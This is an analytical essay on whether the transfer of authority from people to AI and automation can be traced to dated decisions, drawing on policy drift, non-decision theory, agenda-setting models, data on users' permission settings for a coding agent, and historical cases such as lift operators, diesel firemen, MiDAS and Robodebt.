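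A company that buys such a model chooses its vendor at an identifiable time. But it probably doesn't know that it is also choosing which recommendations it can later get, since vendors don't disclose these limits. Park's experiments show what models recommend but not how often managers follow the recommendations, and a manager who ignores the model keeps her real authority however rigid the model is.

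Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions" that includes a transfer of authority and clear specifications of everyone's role. They are describing how organisations should delegate to AI, because they think current practice falls short, so their definition doesn't show that delegation always consists of decisions. The hiring manager who gradually stopped reading applications transferred authority without deciding to do so or specifying anyone's role.

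### Who keeps an outdated rule in place?

Hacker, Pierson and Thelen answer the claim that drift happens without decisions by defining drift as people deliberately holding a rule in place while its context changes. Their simple example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Anyone who wants a lower real minimum wage therefore only has to prevent an increase. With inflation at 3% a year, blocking increases for ten years would cut its value by about a quarter.

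American health insurance shows how deliberate this can be. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, mainly to regulate pensions. According to Hacker, almost nobody noticed a clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which also let them stop sharing medical risks with other firms. As the number of uninsured Americans grew, states tried to expand coverage, but the exemption hindered them. From then on, employers only needed to stop Congress from revising the clause, and they had the lobbying strength to do it.

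Somebody looking only for new laws after 1974 would conclude that nothing had happened, and would miss the identifiable people who blocked proposed changes on particular dates. The same would be true of human sign-off on AI recommendations if doctors asked a legislature to set a minimum review time and insurers' lobbyists got the bill defeated. The legislature's refusal to act would also be a good candidate for a choice that made a difference, because passing the bill could have restored some of the doctors' real authority.

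The reply therefore defends part of the decision view, but it requires a broader definition of a decision event. Much like Utah's refusal to halt the Doctronic pilot, killing the bill leaves in place a rule under which authority is already moving, but it does not itself change who holds authority. An analyst could add blocked updates to the list, but the list would then include acts whose effect depends entirely on what is happening around them. For example, blocking a minimum review time would hardly matter in a hospital where doctors had few AI recommendations to check.

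The reply also doesn't cover every case. Galvin and Hacker write that drift does not require active blocking. Legislators may be unable to assemble a majority, or may have other priorities. In the office whose caseload quadrupled, nobody had proposed an update to block. Even when people do block an update on purpose, observers often can't trace it to them, and *Litigating Policy Drift* notes that policymakers can plausibly deny having intended anything. An analyst could easily mistake neglect for obstruction or the other way round.

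Decisions may come later, once the people harmed by drift organise. Galvin and Hacker studied labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance in the United States, and found that in each, drift pushed old interest groups to adapt and new ones to form. Health care and welfare eventually saw major legislation, while labour law and disability insurance did not. Because they chose cases with both outcomes, the even split doesn't show how often drift leads to reform. Their findings do suggest that the first dated dispute over a sign-off rule that has become a formality could come years after reviewers lost their influence, in which case an event record would show when people noticed the loss rather than when it occurred.

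Voters are unlikely to notice drift early. Galvin and Hacker explain that campaigners against it have to persuade people that an update nobody made would have produced a better result. A patient would find this especially hard to judge, because an approval that took one second looks the same as one that took ten minutes.

Legislators can make drift harder by writing automatic updates into a rule, as they do when they index a benefit to inflation. A sign-off rule could require one reviewer for every 50 cases a day. If the caseload doubled, the employer would have to hire more reviewers, break the rule or ask somebody to relax it.

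## Do defaults and decisions never taken count as events?

A rule that ties the number of reviewers to the number of cases forces an employer to act when the caseload grows. Few offices have such a rule, and in the others people may never think to ask how much a reviewer must read before signing. Political scientists call an outcome a non-decision when it comes about because a question never came up for decision. A non-decision is not a decision event, so if authority often passes to AI this way, even a carefully compiled list of decision events will be incomplete.

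### Questions that nobody raises

The idea comes from a dispute over who ran American cities. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. Different people generally prevailed in each area, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method could find power only where somebody had made a decision, and that powerful groups might also keep a question from coming up at all.

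Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, give the example of school administrators in a small town that researchers called Springdale. The administrators had grievances, but the town's leaders were mostly not professionals, rural values prevailed, and by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators expected their complaints to fail and decided to say nothing, so nobody else made any decision about the grievances.

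Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from deciding not to act. Utah's officials decided not to act when the licensing board asked them to halt the Doctronic pilot and they refused. Suppose instead that nurses at a hospital think its AI is sending the wrong patients home, but say nothing because the director has staked her budget on it. An analyst would have no request or refusal to record.

The best-known study of a non-decision is Matthew Crenson's 1971 comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, which Lukes (1974) discusses at length in *Power*. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary was equally polluted and had a similar population, but did not act until 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party.

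Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep people from raising the issue of air pollution for a long time. When activists did raise it, company executives agreed that the pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One activist thought an open fight might have achieved something.

Gary and East Chicago differed in both their employers and their politics, so comparing them alone cannot establish which difference mattered. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. That supports his explanation, though residents of those cities may have been more worried about their jobs. Lukes accepts that the argument assumes cleaner air would not necessarily have caused unemployment.

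A list of Gary's decisions on air pollution would have no entry for 1949, the year East Chicago passed its ordinance. The comparison suggests that Gary's inaction mattered, but that inaction lasted thirteen years, and an analyst could not identify a particular day on which Gary's leaders failed to act.

Lukes thinks power can work even where nobody has a grievance. People may accept an arrangement because they can't imagine another or think it natural. Someone who has only ever dealt with an AI system at the benefits office, for example, might never think to ask for a human official. A survey would find no complaints whether people were truly content or had never imagined an alternative.

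Lukes suggests telling the two apart by looking at what people do when they get a chance to leave. Many people at the bottom of India's caste system converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism as a way out, which suggests that they had not genuinely agreed to it. A benefits office could run a similar test by offering claimants a human official with no extra wait and counting how many accept.

### Can anyone observe what did not happen?

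Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, argued that non-events raise problems that research cannot overcome. For every event, endless other things could have happened, and somebody has to choose which of them matter. A study of decisions will probably pick up anything that residents wanted and openly pursued. A researcher who counts anything else is replacing the residents' view of what matters with his own.

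Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, says that the data needed to study non-decisions are difficult or impossible to obtain, and that even Bachrach and Baratz had not done empirical research explicitly on the topic. He adds that if people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, an observer can't tell whether somebody's power stopped them or the theory was wrong.

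By 1970 Bachrach and Baratz had redefined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This definition makes non-decisions much easier to date, and it would cover lobbyists who kill a bill on minimum review times. But Wolfinger complained that it seemed to count every win by a decision-maker as a non-decision. Bachrach and Baratz had even counted a Baltimore business association's support for racial integration as a non-decision, because it helped sustain an ideological split between middle-class and militant black residents.

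Lukes objects instead that the new definition, by calling all of this "decisions", hides how an institution can keep a question off the agenda through habits and inaction that nobody chose for that purpose. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) similarly criticizes the concept for mixing up covert control with a general bias in how a system works. A risk model needs to treat the two separately, because an investigator might eventually discover who committed a covert act and when, but a general bias has no author or date.

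Bachrach and Baratz had answered the objection that non-decisions cannot be observed in a 1963 paper. They argued that although nobody can see a non-decision, a researcher can see the suppressed grievance and the rules and values that suppress it. Lukes adds that power may have been exercised even where this is hard to prove. He asks for grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and for a mechanism that stopped them. Crenson's study offers both, since East Chicago shows what a similar population did without a single dominant employer.

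The comparison also partly answers Polsby, because people in East Chicago, not Crenson, made clean air an issue. Researchers could study AI the same way. If one hospital's staff debated how long a doctor should spend on each AI recommendation, and a similar hospital's staff never did, a researcher could plant errors in the recommendations at both and compare how many the doctors caught. A large difference would be evidence that the missing debate mattered, but the absence of debate at the second hospital would still not be a decision event.

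### Take it or leave it

People can also have little control over a question that does come to a vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced a model in which one party makes a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback applies.

Suppose a city's voters want AI to handle 40% of cases at the benefits office. The fallback is no automation, and the official who writes the proposal wants as much automation as possible. If voters dislike too much automation exactly as much as too little, 0% and 80% are equally bad for them, because each is 40 points from what they want. They will accept 79%, which is slightly closer. In general, when the fallback is below the voters' preferred level,

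highest acceptable proposal = 2 × preferred level − fallback

The official's power depends heavily on the fallback:

| Fallback if voters reject | Most the official can get |
|---|---|
| 0% automated | Nearly 80% |
| 20% automated | Nearly 60% |
| 40% automated | 40% |
| 60% automated | 60%, by proposing nothing |

In the last row, voters would accept any share between 20% and 60%, but none would suit the official better than the current 60%, so she never calls a vote. AI continues to handle 60% of cases even though voters want 40%, and the city's records contain no decision on the subject.

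The figures also depend on voters minding each point above 40% as much as each point below it. If they minded each point above it twice as much, the official could get only about 60% when the fallback is zero.

School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, such a district kept at least the previous year's budget in dollar terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

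An official who can make one proposal after another may not need a harsh fallback. Imagine three departments with 30 human staff each, a majority vote on each proposal, and a director who wants to automate everything. Each department cares only about its own staff:

| | Department A | Department B | Department C | Posts automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After vote 1 (A and B in favour) | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
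| After vote 2 (B and C in favour) | 0 | 32 | 1 | 57 |
| After vote 3 (A and C in favour) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 87 |

Two departments gain a post in every vote, yet 87 of the 90 posts are gone by the end. These departments are short-sighted, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that under certain conditions the proposer gets her favourite outcome even when voters look ahead, whatever the initial fallback. The conditions hold when voters are dividing something up, as they are here, but not when the only question is how much to automate, because voters who want 40% and already have 80% will reject anything higher.

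All three votes are decision events, and the record claim is true of them. But someone reading the minutes would see a majority in favour each time, and might not realise that the director's control over the proposals mattered more than any department's vote.

An AI system can have the same advantage as the director. Park points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign. A manager who receives one finished plan from an AI has to compare it with her fallback, which may be a week of doing the work herself. She might accept a plan she would have rejected if the AI had shown her two others.

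### Permission settings

A default is what happens if a person doesn't choose. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but the user can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use this option.

According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) compared with about 5% for new users, Blockchain News reports. Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving every action in advance and started watching for trouble instead. When they use full automatic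 approval, they give up human sign-off but not necessarily control.

Anthropic calls the shift gradual and thinks it suggests that trust builds steadily, but says that part of it may be users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have wanted more automation from the beginning. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

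Keeping the default doesn't guarantee careful review either. Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, while *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) gives 97% for individual commands and describes the prompts as rubber stamps. A high approval rate alone can't show that users aren't reviewing carefully, because if 95% of an agent's commands are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 95% of them. A better test would be to measure what share of the bad commands users reject.

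### Who decided?

Turning on automatic approval is a small decision event, and the user has to do something only because approval is manual by default. If Anthropic made automatic approval the default, the agent could gain the same authority without users doing anything.

To see how this affects a count of decisions, imagine 1,000 users. Two hundred always choose automatic approval, 200 always choose manual approval, and 600 leave the setting as they find it:

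| | Manual default | Automatic default |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose agent acts without asking | 200 | 800 |
| Users who decided to allow it | 200 | 0 |
| Users who switched to manual approval | 0 | 200 |

With the automatic default, four times as many people give up approving each action, but none of them decides to. An analyst who counted only users' decisions to hand over authority would conclude that nothing had happened. The important decision is the designer's, because the other default would have left 600 more people approving each action.

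The 600 users could have changed the setting, which might seem to make them responsible, but their inaction isn't a decision event, since some of them may not have known there was a choice. The designer also needs to have been able to foresee the result. Lukes argues that a drug company exercises power over the public when it sells a drug whose dangers it could have discovered, but that cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone suspected smoking was harmful. Anthropic now has data on how people use its permission settings, so it would have little excuse for failing to foresee the effects of changing the default.

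In some cases, control drifts on a single computer without the user or the designer deciding that it should. Suppose a programmer turns on automatic approval of an AI agent's changes in October for a hobby project. By March she has forgotten about the setting and is using the same setup on her employer's payment system. Her October decision is on record, but it was about the hobby project, and nobody decided that the agent should change the payment system without approval.

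### Giving an omission a date

Risk analysts already include some omissions in event trees. One example is "the pump does not start", which counts as a failure because a pipe has broken and the core needs cooling within a known time. On an ordinary day, an idle pump is not a failure. An operator's failure to open a valve likewise belongs in the tree if a procedure requires her to open it within ten minutes of an alarm.

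The programmer's forgotten setting is more like the pump on an ordinary day, because nothing required her to reconsider it in March. If automatic approval expired every 90 days unless the user renewed it, she would have to decide in January whether to keep it. If she ignored the reminder, the agent would go back to asking for approval. An analyst could then put "user renews automatic approval" in an event tree and estimate its probability from past renewals.

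A sunset clause ends a law or agreement on a set date unless somebody renews it. It can't recover past non-decisions, but it can prevent new ones. The choices it covers leave a record, because continuing the law or agreement requires a dated act.

Utah's one-year agreement with Nolla, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, is a real example. The state announced it on 5 October 2026, so officials should have to decide around autumn 2027 whether to renew it. Refusing to halt the Doctronic pilot required no new agreement, but if officials did nothing about Nolla, its permission would end. An event tree could have separate branches for renewal on the same terms, renewal with more review, and expiry.

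The tree would still leave out much of what happens before the renewal date. If Nolla treated 20 patients a week, advance approval by a physician would end in the sixth week. Monthly review of a sample would replace weekly review of every prescription in the twenty-sixth week. The one-year limit doesn't make officials reconsider either change when that change takes effect. The renewal date also wouldn't show whether the physicians had begun to skim.

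The renewal might also be a formality, since an official with thirty agreements to renew in an afternoon could sign them all without reading them. Nolla's first renewal is a year away, so there is no evidence yet of how carefully Utah will handle it.

A sunset clause can also give the company more bargaining power, because AI prescribing stops if the agreement expires. Suppose officials would like the AI to handle 40% of the state's acne prescriptions, and Nolla offers to renew only if it can handle nearly 80%. Under Romer and Rosenthal's assumptions, the officials accept. Automatic renewal would weaken the threat of expiry, but it would also let the agreement continue without anyone having to decide.

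Utah could avoid both problems by choosing a less drastic fallback. If nobody renewed the agreement in time, Nolla could return to its original terms, under which a physician approves every prescription in advance. The deadline would still produce an event that an analyst could record, and officials could turn down a bad offer without cutting patients off from the service.

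## When automation removed human approval in the past, can the moment be dated?

Utah will not have to decide whether to renew Nolla's agreement until 2027, but many older transfers of work from people to machines are complete, and courts, inquiries and historians have reconstructed some of them in detail. Each has up to three dates that are easy to confuse: when a machine could do the task (capability), when the rule requiring a person ended (permission), and when people stopped doing it (practice). An event tree can represent the transfer as one entry if these dates are close together, but if they are decades apart, an analyst who picks the wrong one will look for the decision in the wrong period.

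The six cases below run from the 1920s to 2019 and vary in how much human judgement they involved. Benefits officers in Michigan and Australia decided whether somebody owed money, which is close to human approval. Firemen on diesel locomotives and third members of cockpit crews assisted and kept watch, and after their jobs were removed, other people still drove the trains and flew the aircraft.

### Lift operators in New York

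Lift operators used to start the car and stop it level with the floor by hand. Stopping accurately at high speed was hard to automate until engineers invented micro-levelling in the early 1920s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Some busy buildings used lifts with dual controls. An operator ran the car during the morning, noon and evening rush hours and passengers pressed the buttons the rest of the time, so the lift switched between manual and automatic control about six times a day.

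New York City (1938) defined a "self-service elevator" in its building code, which suggests that owners could install one by then. But the city still had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950. By 1963 it had 10,000, according to union president Thomas Shortman in a press report reproduced by Real Time 1960s. The number fell by an average of about 9% a year. Shortman expected the job to disappear within a decade.

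Tens of thousands of people were still operating lifts in 1950, so the end of the practice cannot be dated to the 1945 strike by New York's operators. Popular histories tend to name a single turning point, and Gizmodo names this strike, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. It may have persuaded some owners to order automatic lifts.

Passengers also slowed the change. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* explains that lift operators stayed on partly because they made people feel safe. As late as 1963, some young women in New York refused to board an empty automatic lift and waited for half a dozen other passengers.

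In a 1953 newspaper clipping collected by Pessimists Archive, the head of a union branch representing 4,000 operators and starters tells tenants that automatic lifts won't lower their rent and that operators prevent robberies. He may have appealed to tenants because no single authority was deciding the matter. Each owner chose when to convert a building, so the record claim could be true of every building in New York. Yet there is no sign that anybody decided the city should do without operators. *Section 27-982* of the later New York City Administrative Code regulates the result of those choices by requiring emergency signals in lifts without operators.

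### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the boiler. Diesels have no fire to tend, and from the time they began to replace steam locomotives, railroads and unions argued over whether they needed firemen. By late 1947 the Pennsylvania Railroad was running three small diesels in its yards without firemen, and the union was holding a strike vote. The dispute reached a Presidential Emergency Board, one of the panels that US presidents appoint to investigate rail conflicts, and the board's *PEB 061 Report* describes it.

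Each of the three engines carried 88,000 pounds on its driving wheels. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 070 Report* deals with a claim to abolish an exception for yard engines below 90,000 pounds. A diesel does not start to need a second man at 90,000 pounds, so that limit probably came more from bargaining than from engineering.

On 2 November 1959, two days after a three-year truce over work rules expired, the railroads demanded the right to decide when to use firemen on freight and yard diesels. They estimated that all unnecessary work cost them more than $500 million a year, according to Horowitz in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. A presidential commission reported on the dispute in February 1962, but its report did not bind either side, the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 154 Report* notes. The commission considered firemen unnecessary except on passenger trains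 and suggested removing most of the jobs as people left. Management agreed to negotiate on that basis, but the unions refused, The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported.

Congress then imposed compulsory arbitration for the first time, to prevent a national rail strike, according to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 177 Report*. In November 1963 the arbitrators ruled that almost all the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", Time reported. The railroads could eliminate 90% of the positions they considered superfluous.

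Even this award did not end the work on one day, since the railroads were to phase the jobs out. They could not run a yard engine without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, which stops a locomotive if the driver lets go (*Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.*, D.C. Circuit, 1969). The award lasted two years, and the two sides were still in court over crews in January 1970.

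The award almost certainly changed what happened in the following years, because the unions had blocked the railroads until then. It is less certain that it changed where the industry ended up. Railway Age's *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size* claims that no union has ever done more than slow new technology down. That is a trade magazine's sweeping opinion, but if it is right about firemen, the arbitrators changed only the timing.

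### The third seat in the cockpit

Airlines and pilots in the United States argued over whether an airliner needed a third crew member. *The third man*, by the government historian Komons (1987), dates the controversy from 1947 to 1981. In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a new airliner, the DC-9-80, for a minimum crew of two.

The pilots' union planned a walkout for 2 March 1981 and called it off in return for an outside review. Three days later the president appointed a three-person task force to review the FAA's decision and advise on the crews of upcoming aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) reported on 2 July. It found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely without a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

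Permission for this aircraft therefore dates from August 1980, and the task force confirmed it eleven months later. If the task force had disagreed, the FAA would have come under strong pressure to reconsider. Airlines could also choose their crew size. The Australian airline Ansett ordered its Boeing 767s with three crew positions although Boeing planned to certify a two-pilot version, according to Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three*. Airlines dropped the third crew member at different times, as they replaced their fleets.

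The argument is now about the second pilot. In *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), the same union, ALPA, opposes smaller crews and reports that both passenger and cargo airlines are investigating them.

### The floor of the New York Stock Exchange

Each stock on the exchange had a specialist, a trader who ran its auction on the floor and sometimes bought or sold for his own account. In the 1990s, electronic networks were matching orders without specialists. In Markets Media, Lou Pastina describes how the pressure grew as the networks challenged the older markets and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered prices in pennies from 2000. He says "the final blow" was a later regulation that made exchanges send each order to whichever market showed the best price.

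The New York Stock Exchange applied in 2004 to combine its trading floor with much more automatic trading, calling the result the Hybrid Market. The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2006), lists seven amendments to the proposal. The order is dated 22 March 2006, but a pilot had been running since December 2005. Electronic systems already dominated almost every other major securities market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Wins Approval for Wider Use of Automated Trading Systems*.

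The new system then reached one group of stocks after another. The last phase started in October 2006. Investment Executive's *NYSE receives SEC approval for full Hybrid Market rollout* (2006) reported that the exchange added 399 securities on 6 December alone and expected to finish in early January. People on the floor accounted for 15% of trading volume in the month before a stock joined the system and 11% in the month after. Most of the volume was therefore already trading without them before the change, and some still went through them afterwards. Trading costs and short-term price swings rose over the same two months, which suggests that the floor had still been useful. The exchange meanwhile announced that it would close one of its five trading rooms, according to Finextra's *Nyse sees surge in electronic execution*.

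The exchange also had a rule requiring human approval. A specialist adding to his own holding could make certain purchases only in some market conditions or with a floor official's approval. On 5 October 2006, the SEC approved a trial of revised restrictions. That change has an exact date, but it concerned specialists' own trades and is little help in dating when machines took over everyone else's.

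The exchange could have kept its slower auction, at the risk of losing business. It had less reason to do so after 2006, when it merged with an electronic trading company and became a for-profit business with public shareholders, as Vanek Smith (2007) reported in *Trading the floor for the computer*.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS (Open Minds, *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System*, 2017). MiDAS paid benefits, collected taxes from employers and decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight.

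By the middle of 2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate applies to cases in which the computer made the determination (Associated Press, 2017), so it should not be applied to all 53,633. The state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). Early reports counted more than 20,000 people wrongly accused, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) later estimated about 40,000.

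One cause was a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* explains that MiDAS often accused people without all the necessary information. A law professor told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could also send five or six notices of ineligibility where an official might have sent one, and follow each with a notice of fraud.

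MiDAS never did this task reliably, so there is no capability date. There may be no permission date either. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, said that running the system fully automatically broke federal law. If he was right, nobody had validly lifted the requirement for a person to be involved.

Only the change in practice has a clear date, October 2013. That is when the effect began, but the choice to leave out human review was made earlier, when the system was designed. An outsider watching for decisions to give up control would have seen an agency replacing an old computer.

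### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much income support. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which explains the method used before it. Computers compared tax records with what recipients had declared, and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would contact the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, ask the employer for details.

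The new scheme was to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken officers about 43 years at the old rate. The scheme could meet its savings target only by reducing or removing the officers' role, and the commission found that this was the intention.

The department spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year instead of asking employers. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other six. The calculation put her income at A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so produced a debt she did not owe.

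The approvals have exact dates. On 20 February 2015 the social services minister signed a brief that allowed officials to develop the proposal and warned that it would need a change in the law. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the proposal without knowing what it involved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the Royal Commission's finding that the committee's papers did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle to it. The report also found that an official had intentionally misled another department while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

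Officers lost their real authority before the computer took over their work. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and then a manual version in which staff still handled the cases but could raise a debt from tax data alone if the recipient did not reply. The online system followed in July 2016, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. That September the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, which meant contacting as many people each week as officers had reviewed in a year.

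*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying Robodebt debts. According to a Senate committee in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, the department had largely handed the work of checking the figures to welfare recipients. Unlike officers, recipients had no legal power to demand records from an employer, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

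Robodebt has no single error rate. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Some of them may have owed money, but averaging could not show how much.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Capability | Permission | Practice | Who chose | Alternative | Reversed? |
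|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operators, New York | Early 1920s | By 1938, with no known repeal | Mostly after 1950 | Building owners | Keep operators, or use them at busy hours | No |
| Firemen on US diesels | By 1947 on small yard engines | Arbitration award, 1963 | Gradually after 1963 | Railroads, and arbitrators appointed under an Act of Congress | Keep firemen | No, despite years of litigation |
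| Third cockpit crew member | By 1980, in the FAA's judgement | August 1980 for the DC-9-80 | As airlines changed fleets | The FAA, manufacturers and airlines | Order aircraft with three positions | No |
| New York Stock Exchange floor | 1990s, on rival networks | 22 March 2006 | Largely before October 2006 | The exchange and the SEC | Keep the slower auction | No |
| MiDAS | Never reliably | None known, legality disputed | October 2013 | A state agency | Have staff decide | Yes, from autumn 2015 |
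| Robodebt | Never lawfully | Cabinet committee, 25 March 2015, with no change in the law | Weakened in 2015, ended in 2016 | Officials, a minister and a Cabinet committee | Officer review, or a new law | Yes, from November 2019 |

People went on operating lifts for about forty years after the machines could do the work, whereas in the two benefits systems officials removed people before the machine could do the work. Cost explains part of the difference. New York's lifts had to be rebuilt one at a time, while an agency could apply new software to every claimant in the state at once.

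The date when automation was permitted is a poor guide to when it replaced human approval. For lifts, that date is at least 25 years too early, since 10,000 operators were still working in 1963. For the stock exchange it is too late, and for MiDAS there might be no such date.

### Did one act settle the matter?

The 1963 award comes closest to a single act that settled a dispute. The railroads had wanted for years to drop firemen, but the unions had prevented it until the award, which was binding, gave the railroads most of what they asked for. The award meets the definition of a decision event, and the difference claim is plausible for at least the rest of that decade.

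Robodebt depended on a short series of acts, and a refusal at any of several points could have stopped it. If the minister had insisted on the legal change mentioned in his brief, the government would have had to ask Parliament to alter people's entitlements retrospectively. The Royal Commission was sure that this would have met opposition. The launch of MiDAS also had an immediate effect, but the more important choice, about its design, came earlier and is harder to date.

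The task force on cockpit crews ratified a decision that the FAA had already made, and the SEC ratified a change that had already happened in other markets. Both ratifications still mattered, because the task force could have sided with the pilots, and floor trading fell measurably as each group of stocks joined the new system. But electronic trading began before the SEC approved it, so the approval can't have been its cause.

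No single act can be found that automated lifts across a whole city. An event tree could include one owner's decision to convert one building, but a forecast for New York would need the total number of lift operators and how fast it was falling.

### Unions and inquiries leave records

Only one case in six lacked a decisive act, but that is weak support for modeling disempowerment as a chain of decisions. Historians know about these cases because somebody fought over them or investigated them. The firemen's union represented about 27,800 of the 670,000 employees of the large railroads, or 4.1%, according to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 164 Report*. Its members could threaten to stop the country's trains, so presidents, Congress and the courts all dealt with the dispute over their jobs. A manager who stopped asking a clerk to check invoices would have left no similar record.

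Even a powerful inquiry can struggle to establish what happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, but it still found so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rely on emails, briefs and other documents. In Michigan, a newspaper obtained records about the data fault through a freedom of information request. Few offices that automate a task will attract that much attention.

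An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 30 of 100 transfers to machines involved a clear decision, and that courts, unions and inquiries documented 24 of those 30, because there was something to dispute, but only 7 of the other 70. A historian would then have 31 cases, and 24 of them, or 77%, would involve a clear decision, compared with 30% of all transfers.

Failures also attract more attention. MiDAS and Robodebt are documented because they harmed many people who could show that the system was wrong. If an agency had automated the same work with few errors, it would have been just as clear a case of lost human review, but no inquiry would have established when it happened.

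Investigators also find more acts when they look more thoroughly. Robodebt appeared to begin with one budget measure, but the Royal Commission found a brief, an approval, a pilot, a manual version and an online launch. Services Australia, the agency that now runs benefits, lists four versions of the programme under different names. If somebody investigated New York's lifts as closely, they might find thousands of decisions by owners, and perhaps a few by insurers or lift manufacturers that mattered more than the rest.

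A random sample of tasks that no longer require a person would be fairer, as with clinics that use AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions in the public service. These would help future historians, but only with decisions that officials recognised as important at the time.

### What people managed to reverse

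Michigan and Australia both reversed their automated benefits systems, Michigan within about two years and Australia in a little over three. In autumn 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported that by January 2017 staff had moved away from the automated system and the agency's director had a different job. Repairing the harm took much longer, with Michigan claimants waiting nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

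Australia missed its first chance to reverse Robodebt. The department paused the online system in January 2017, after many press reports about false debts. The Ombudsman then investigated, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled him. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

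Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. In August 2018 outside lawyers advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department responsible for the policy never had the draft finalised. Only a court case and advice from the government's most senior legal adviser ended the practice. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

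These reversals were possible partly because people who understood the old method were still available and victims could prove errors with payslips. Both governments also had money to hire staff. The AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* quotes an Australian minister saying the government had created thousands of permanent posts to put "the 'human' back into human services".

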